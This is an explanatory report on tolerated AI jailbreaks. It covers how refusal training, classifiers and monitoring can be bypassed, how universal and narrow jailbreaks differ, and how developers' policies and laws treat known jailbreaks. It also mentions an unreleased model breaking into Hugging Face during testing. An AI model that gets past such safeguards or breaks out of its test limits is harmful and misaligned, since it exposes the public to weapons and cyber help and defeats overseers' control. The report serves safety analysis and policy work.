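# When a Known and Tolerated AI Jailbreak Becomes Unacceptable as Models Improve

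## What a jailbreak is and why developers leave some open

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers worry most about output that gives practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They learn of jailbreaks from their own testers, outside researchers and social media, and they fix many of them. They leave others open because the harm looks small or because the fix would block too much legitimate use. A tolerated jailbreak is one that the developer knows about and has decided, openly or by inaction, not to fix for now. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on the model's capabilities, which increase with new models.

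### How a model comes to refuse

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it dangerous, so they can often answer questions that their developers would rather they didn't. Developers respond with refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down requests they consider dangerous, but it works imperfectly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to stop.

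Developers rely heavily on safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes rules about what to block and what to allow, produces training examples from those rules, trains the classifier on them and then checks that it flags the right things. When a classifier flags an exchange with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, the system sends the request to a weaker model.

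An input classifier reads only the request and an output classifier reads only the answer, so either can miss a harm that shows only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's older pair of input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found 13 serious ways past the pair in 695,000 queries and 2 past the single classifier in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

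Access controls determine who can use which model. Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Developers also search past conversations for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Monitoring and bans can't undo answers the model has already given, but they limit how long an attacker can continue.

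The term "safeguards" covers refusal training, classifiers, access controls, monitoring and bans. A jailbreak may beat one layer and fail at the next. An attacker who gets past the refusal training still has to get the answer past the output classifier, and one who gets past both may lose the account once monitoring detects the misuse.

### What a jailbreak can reach

A classifier that screens for harmful requests will sometimes block a harmless one, which is called a false positive, and sometimes let a harmful one through. Letting a harmful request through can do far more damage, so developers set the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these deliberately blocked, probably harmless requests the safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier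 launch. A jailbreak that only gets requests in this margin past the classifier may therefore give an attacker nothing useful.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that was, by Anthropic's account, of this minor kind. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. The US government disagreed with Anthropic's assessment that the jailbreak was minor, and its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

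A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few behaviours, and it becomes harmful when such a behaviour lies beyond the margin. For example, a prompt might get a model to write working ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion, while every other forbidden request still fails. Anthropic expects such jailbreaks to usually be of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That seems right for attacks that take many steps, but it is less convincing when a single output does the damage. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a rating for this reason, for instance when a narrow technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

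A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, or across several domains. The best-known example, "Do Anything Now", dates from the launch of ChatGPT. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, users could add it to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content, and get an answer.

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on how many questions it must work on. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of the questions in a domain, so six out of eight would be enough. Their main result is that nobody broke the final system in more than 1,700 hours of trying, but here breaking it meant getting detailed answers to all eight.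 To interpret "no universal jailbreak found", a reader needs to know which of the two standards the developer used.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. After a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he presented as sensitive material from Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. A company that uses a definition this strict will classify fewer of the exploits it tolerates as jailbreaks.

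### Why known jailbreaks stay open

Developers leave some jailbreaks open partly because no safeguard can perfectly separate the requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. A model learns when to refuse from training examples, and CNAS points out that better examples make this more accurate but never exact. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Drawing on Google's experience, Brown and Jaycox (2024) had similarly written in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that any given model might have infinitely many possible jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them might be infeasible.

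These points apply to jailbreaks in general and are a poor reason for leaving a particular one open. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. A better argument is the economic one that closing a jailbreak achieves little if the next is as easy to find. Vassilev also reasons from economics, but he wants developers to keep searching and patching until a new exploit costs more to find than attackers can afford.

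Each time developers tighten safeguards, harmless users get worse service, and this is probably the most important day-to-day reason for leaving some jailbreaks open. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", the system switched him to a weaker model. The new classifier introduced in response to the Amazon report also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

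Classifiers do block fewer harmless requests as they improve, though. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update two months after launch, in which staff rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail and then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar drop for weapons-related classifiers on real traffic, where an earlier generation refused 0.38% of requests and the newer system flagged 0.05%. A developer who declined a fix last year because it would have blocked too many people may no longer have that reason to decline it.

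Some blocked content is also freely available. Google's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible and harmful answers that anyone can find online (Google, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same exclusion. Anthropic reasons similarly about software vulnerabilities. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding those that other widely available models cannot find, but it is far more relaxed about the rest, since defenders need to find and fix them too.

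A jailbreak that reveals a single fact is largely excusable if the fact is already available elsewhere. Availability is a weaker excuse when a jailbreak helps with a long task, because a model can select, assemble and correct material that a novice would otherwise have to piece together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet.

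### Acceptance, delay and silence

From outside, an open jailbreak looks the same whatever the reason for it, but the reasons call for different responses.

Google's position is the clearest case of open acceptance. Brown and Jaycox give several reasons why the company kept jailbreaks out of its bounty. Besides the infinite supply, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, which makes the impact hard to assess. They also note that nobody has good rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because the bounty pays the first person to report a problem. A later bounty dedicated to AI kept the exclusion but still encouraged people to report such problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The exclusion does not commit Google to leaving any given jailbreak open, and Brown and Jaycox say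 the company works on mitigations all the time.

A jailbreak may also stay open because fixing it is a low priority. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological-weapons information, and it focuses mainly on that kind. A narrow jailbreak earns no such reward and presumably gets less attention. Reports can also stall because the same prompt may give different answers on different tries. Google's staff sometimes cannot tell whether a report is mistaken or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. Of the 140-odd reports on generative AI that Google received in the first year of its programme, about one in six led to a mitigation, much the same rate as for its ordinary software bugs.

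Some jailbreak reports go unanswered. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak that had been public for over seven months, and they developed it into a universal one. Of the large developers they wrote to, several never replied, and others said the problem fell outside their bounty programmes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, offer a partial explanation from a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, the scope of each is hard to work out, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic existed. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it five times.

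Someone judging a tolerated jailbreak therefore needs to know whether anyone has assessed it. Google's acceptance comes with written reasons that an outsider can test against a new model. A place in a queue suggests that someone has ranked the jailbreak by harm, at least roughly. An unanswered email isn't evidence about harm either way, and if it went to the wrong address, the people who could fix the problem may never have heard of it.

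### What changes when the model changes

A developer who tolerates a jailbreak is judging its risk in one model at one time, but the technique can still work on later models. The same prompt that gets textbook chemistry from a weak model may get expert troubleshooting from its successor.

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that stronger models are harder to jailbreak. Across models attacked in a public competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend instead on how much effort the developer had put into defences. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression testing, in which the company re-runs jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against a new model to check whether they still work. The model tested was GPT-6 Astra, the first that OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber capability.

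A jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to the flaw just before then would have been very serious. The same jailbreak today scores zero for what it adds, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the baseline, meaning the tools an attacker is assumed to have anyway. It can rise because the model improved or fall because the baseline did.

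Uplift also depends on how much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues ran two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give 25%. The jailbreak tax, the share of normal performance lost, was about 34% for the first and 56% for the second. A developer might reasonably tolerate a jailbreak that ruins the answers. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and these gave accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards, so a large tax from one technique doesn't guarantee a large tax from the next.

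The effort an attacker needs can rise or fall quickly. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of one model and over 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. Cunningham and colleagues' system then held for 1,700 hours in tests published in January 2026. CNAS reports that the institute developed a stronger method of attack in February and by April had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The comparison is loose because these are different companies' systems under different tests. Still, a developer who relies on a jailbreak being hard to find runs the risk that a new method will make it easier within a few weeks.

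The last factor is the time to fix, which runs from a confirmed report to a working remediation, meaning any step that removes or reduces the risk. A developer that can retrain a classifier in days can leave a minor jailbreak open and monitor it, provided it notices when the jailbreak is no longer minor. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot patch the copies already on other people's machines, so it has to judge before release whether a jailbreak will remain tolerable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

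## What company policies and laws allow to remain open

The largest AI developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These policies describe in general terms how hard the safeguards should be to get past, but they rarely discuss individual jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a policy permits on one model may therefore be unacceptable on a successor that crosses a threshold.

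### How crossing a threshold changes what is acceptable

Anthropic crossed such a threshold in May 2025, or at least decided to act as if it had. Until then its models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which relied mainly on refusal training, automated detection and a usage policy. ASL-2 in effect tolerated universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that many were publicly known and could get around the refusals of most AI models at the time.

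Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches that threshold when it could substantially help people with only a basic scientific or technical education to acquire, make or use such weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 standard, which calls for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The public jailbreaks had not changed, but Anthropic now had to stop them from working, at first only for biological weapons.

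OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical covers abilities that create a new kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance.

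OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A jailbreak that could at worst help with ordinary fraud falls outside the framework, however capable the model is. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

The two companies don't track the same dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 concerned software vulnerabilities, so no threshold in this policy determined whether Anthropic could leave it open. Standards for judging a cyber jailbreak of a Claude model have to come from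 elsewhere, such as the company's usage policy or its draft severity scale.

### The jailbreaks that ASL-3 leaves open

Anthropic did not try to stop every weapons jailbreak under ASL-3. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It considered stricter readings that would have required it to guard against unlikely routes as well, or to be 100% effective against the likely ones, but rejected them because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

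After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak can give that much help only if it works on most questions in the domain and leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and ASL-3 is mostly an attempt to keep attackers from obtaining one.

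ASL-3 does not cover single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although the safeguards often block them anyway. Jailbreaks that badly degrade the model's answers matter less because Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to help an attacker much. Narrow jailbreaks also matter less.

Anthropic also accepted some risk from highly effective universal jailbreaks that stay private, which an attacker might find alone or buy on the black market. It judged both unlikely because the attacker would have to obtain the technique well before all the red-teamers, bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online. This reasoning is plausible for a determined amateur but less reassuring for a state laboratory, which could employ better testers than the public has and would have no reason to publish what they find.

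Most of this reasoning assumes that attackers need help over a long period, which is likely to become less true as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan from a model and then carry it out over months without further help. It considered this less likely, left it out of the main analysis and said that its protection against such threats was weaker. But an attacker needs to ask fewer questions if a model plans well or does more of the work in one session, so a jailbreak that works briefly or on only a few questions becomes more dangerous. Anthropic lists the length of access an attacker needs among the things to monitor, so such a change should lead it to reconsider jailbreaks that once seemed too narrow to matter.

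Jailbreaks that make a model's answers worse deserve the same reconsideration. If a technique halves every model's ability, a jailbroken strong model may still be more capable than a weak model at full ability.

### Higher bars for stronger attackers

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic sets out how hard a model should be to jailbreak at each threshold. The standard depends on who might want to misuse the model.

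A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

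The adverbs "reliably" and "sustainably" leave room for some known jailbreaks. On a natural reading, a technique that succeeds once in fifty tries isn't reliable, and one that the developer closes within a few days isn't sustainable. The developer may also rely on detecting misuse quickly and acting on it, instead of restricting what the model will answer. A jailbreak could then stay open if monitoring catches the people who use it before they make much progress.

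The next threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold when it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. At this level even well-resourced attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". A technique that takes a group of experts two months to develop might be tolerable at the lower threshold, because few amateurs could reproduce it, but unacceptable at this one. For models that can automate the work of large research teams, the developer should also be able to rule out significant help to groups backed by leading states.

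These bars are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them. The policy lists the company's own plans in a separate column. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company, regardless of what competitors did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic replaced that commitment in a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

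Anthropic's plan for non-novel weapons comes close to its recommendation. The company plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation it deployed, and it expects to meet the recommended bar continuously, though it doesn't guarantee this. The gap is wider for novel weapons, where Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats, but does not state that it expects to withstand a well-resourced team. If researchers showed that such a team could reliably jailbreak a Claude model beyond the novel-weapons threshold, they would show that Anthropic was falling short of its own recommendation, but not necessarily that it had broken its plan.

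Anthropic makes firmer commitments about models that can automate AI research. If it develops one and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet. Neither commitment applies in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are at a similar stage and at least one is careless.

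*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the rewrite a mixed review. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### What OpenAI has to show

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a High model, they must be in place before release, and for a Critical model, during development as well. OpenAI's staff can establish that the safeguards meet this standard by showing one or more of three things: that the model is robust, so malicious users can't get dangerous help from it; that monitoring stops such users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale; or that the people with access to the model won't misuse it.

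OpenAI can therefore leave a known jailbreak open without breaching the framework, provided that another safeguard deals with the danger. This is sensible when the other safeguard is independent. If monitoring relies on a classifier that the same jailbreak fools, the developer should not count it as a second safeguard.

For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. The framework suggests several measures, including how common jailbreaks have been in past deployments and how long the company takes to patch a new one, but gives no values for them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

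OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold for the first time in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. In such a case, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

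OpenAI then partly halted training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for models that the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale training continued. The slowdown was also a response to a separate incident. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

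In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, saying it needed a broader approach. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. It does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November statement, covers safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI has published test results for Astra's resistance to cyber jailbreaks, but the framework under which it classified the model does not set a level of resistance that a Critical model must reach, so outsiders can't tell what result would have counted as failure.

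Google DeepMind relies on similar internal judgment. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold, needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body within the company must find it adequate. Google can revise the case after release as testers discover new weaknesses. This version of the framework sets no limit on known jailbreaks and no deadline for closing one.

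### When rival models can do the same

Developers often defend leaving a jailbreak open by pointing out that other companies' models give the same help. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the use of this argument.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. However, the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a jailbreak might stay open without OpenAI meeting these conditions, including public acknowledgment.

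Anthropic makes it harder to rely quietly on a comparison with rivals' models. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and commits to acknowledging in it any significant absolute risk, even if its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

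Both companies also compare their models with tools from a fixed past year. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help beyond what a novice could get with the tools of 2021. Under ASL-3, Anthropic counted harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. A fixed year prevents standards from gradually slipping as each company excuses a jailbreak of its own model because another company's latest model gives the same help. Anthropic's policy sets no such year for cyberattacks, so the company could judge the jailbreak from Amazon's researchers against other current models.

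### Figures, deadlines and re-testing

Anyone deciding whether a jailbreak can stay open will want to know how many are too many, how quickly to fix one and when to test it again. The published policies cover only some of these questions.

| Policy | Figure for open jailbreaks | Deadline | When the company must look again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (2025) | Expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks on 1 day in 5–10, or fewer | Corrective action within 30 days of learning of a meaningful change | Before deploying a novel model, and at least once a year |
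| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | None | None for jailbreaks | Every three to six months, and on public release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None | None for jailbreaks | When a new deployment might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses, or when safeguards seem not to work |

Anthropic expected that on one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year, anyone could find a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons by searching the internet. It allowed that the figure could be lower, and thought such jailbreaks would probably damage the model's answers at least somewhat. The figure is a forecast, so exceeding it would not breach anything. If public jailbreaks became far more frequent, Anthropic thought it very likely that it would notice and consider burdensome remedies. The forecast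 gives outsiders something to check, which the later policies do not.

The 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken the arguments in its report, so a minor jailbreak would never trigger it. Anthropic aimed to fix individual jailbreaks within days to weeks, depending on the threat. Under ASL-3, it also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they didn't meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. That requirement automatically becomes stricter as models improve, because a more capable model can help an attacker more in the same number of days. Version 3.4 keeps the ASL-3 protections but omits the 30-day deadline, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still considers itself bound by that deadline.

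None of these policies requires a developer to re-run its known jailbreaks on each new model. Before deploying a novel model under the 2025 arrangements, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer had to consider, among other things, whether effective universal jailbreaks were publicly available and whether the classifiers covered the right subjects, but could do that from existing records. OpenAI does re-run old jailbreaks, as its tests of GPT-6 Astra show, but its Preparedness Framework does not require this.

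OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse the safeguards of earlier ones, with little additional stress-testing. This saves a lot of work when successive models are similar, but a jailbreak the company judged harmless on an older model could carry over to a more capable one without anyone reassessing it.

Developers can set strict deadlines when they want to. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 sends a highest-priority alert when one of the company's models appears to have violated a critical security boundary during training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Its published framework has no equivalent rule for when a user jailbreaks a released model.

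### What the law adds

The main laws that bear on a known jailbreak are the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). They mostly require developers to assess risks, explain their decisions and report serious incidents. Neither specifies how many jailbreaks a model may have. The EU Code comes closest to addressing them, because it calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure and gives jailbreaking as an example.

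OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company intends to comply with both. Its most useful requirement here is that when OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after its safeguards, it must document why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". To do this well, a developer would have to write down in advance what would make its open jailbreaks unacceptable, such as a new capability or a technique that spreads beyond experts. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing these conditions, so outsiders may have to ask for them.

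For models under the EU Act, OpenAI must also carry out a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. It then updates its report on the model as appropriate. The company's examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It doesn't list a newly found jailbreak, but one that defeated a safeguard the justification relied on would surely qualify.

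Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer by the Code's criteria. The exemption for unchanged capabilities doesn't suit jailbreaks well, since an unchanged model becomes more dangerous when someone finds an easier way past its safeguards. In that case, an update depends on the company's duty to respond when its justifications are undermined, and the company has to notice that they have been.

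The legal definitions also cover smaller disasters than the company's own policy. In this framework, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A jailbreak that could help someone poison a few hundred people might therefore matter under the law but not be severe enough for the Preparedness Framework to apply.

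SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives the framework's wording some legal force but doesn't make vague commitments more precise. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. It defines these largely by harm that has already occurred, so a developer probably doesn't have to report a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't fully describe its legal position.

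In the United States, companies also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. At present, only a company itself can check whether it has assessed each known jailbreak. If the standards cover known jailbreaks, auditors could check this too.

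### How strong an argument has to be

Neither "strong argument" nor "sufficiently minimize" specifies how confident the developer has to be. If two companies found the same jailbreak in equally capable models, one could fix it and the other could leave it open, and both could maintain that they had met their standard. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

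Anthropic argued in 2025 that nobody yet has the real-world statistics to calculate how likely AI is to help someone carry out a CBRN attack, so a numerical target for robustness would be hard to justify. It later stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need because it had found such lists too rigid. OpenAI similarly describes the safeguards and measures in its framework as illustrations, many of which need further research, and relies on the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group.

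This argument is persuasive about the probability of a catastrophe, which is unknown, but much less so about jailbreaks, which developers can count and time. Anthropic has estimated how often a dangerous jailbreak would be publicly available, and OpenAI names time to patch as a possible measure. Either company could publish a maximum for these measures without knowing the odds of a biological attack. A fixed deadline might sometimes push staff into a hasty fix that blocks many harmless users, but that is a reason to allow exceptions and explain them rather than to have no deadline.

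The vagueness would matter less if someone outside the company judged the arguments. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ultimately do so, probably through regulation, and it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports. For now, its policy requires such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

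## Measuring how much ability a jailbroken model keeps

The first check for whether an old jailbreak has become more dangerous on a new model is to give the model a capability test twice, once normally and once through the jailbreak, and compare the scores. Confirming that the jailbreak still works isn't enough, because it can get past the safeguards and still make the model worse at its task. If the developer has the same pair of scores for the older model, it can see how much the jailbroken model has improved since the developer decided to leave the jailbreak open.

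### Calculating the jailbreak tax

Written as a formula, the jailbreak tax d is:

d = (N − J) / N

N is the normal score, J is the jailbroken score, and d is the tax, the fraction of the normal score lost through the jailbreak. A model that scores 80% normally and 60% through a jailbreak has a tax of 25%. Since J = N × (1 − d), the jailbroken score rises when the normal score rises or the tax falls.

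A newer model can have more ability than its predecessor and also lose a smaller share of it when jailbroken. Suppose an older model scores 50% normally and loses 33.1% of that score when jailbroken, while its successor scores 80% and loses 7.7% of that. The jailbroken scores are then 33.5% and 73.8%. Normal ability has grown 1.6 times and jailbroken ability 2.2 times, so a developer who followed only the normal scores would underestimate the growth in jailbroken ability. The normal scores here are invented, but the two losses are averages that Anthropic measured on real models.

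Testers usually run this check on harmless questions from a related subject, such as ordinary biology instead of weapons biology. These questions have known answers, and the model answers them without a jailbreak, so testers can compare its scores with and without one.

If the model refuses some questions even with the jailbreak, the tester should leave those out when calculating the tax and measure separately how often the jailbreak works. Suppose a jailbreak gets an answer on one attempt in five, and 70% of those answers are correct. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give a score of 14%, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get answers, and about 70% of them will be correct.

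### Early evidence that jailbreaks spoil answers

Researchers noticed the tax when published jailbreaks proved less useful than claimed. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Jailbreaks had been overrated partly because many studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues found that this method scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns of a related mistake, grading an answer by how harmful it sounds. An answer can contain toxic language without any real help, or the reverse.

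Souly and colleagues then measured ability separately from willingness. In one experiment, they ran 37 jailbreaks on a model that would have answered anyway because its makers had removed its safety training. In the other, they ran the same jailbreaks on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse. This was reassuring for developers, but an attacker who picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each forbidden question would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models tested.

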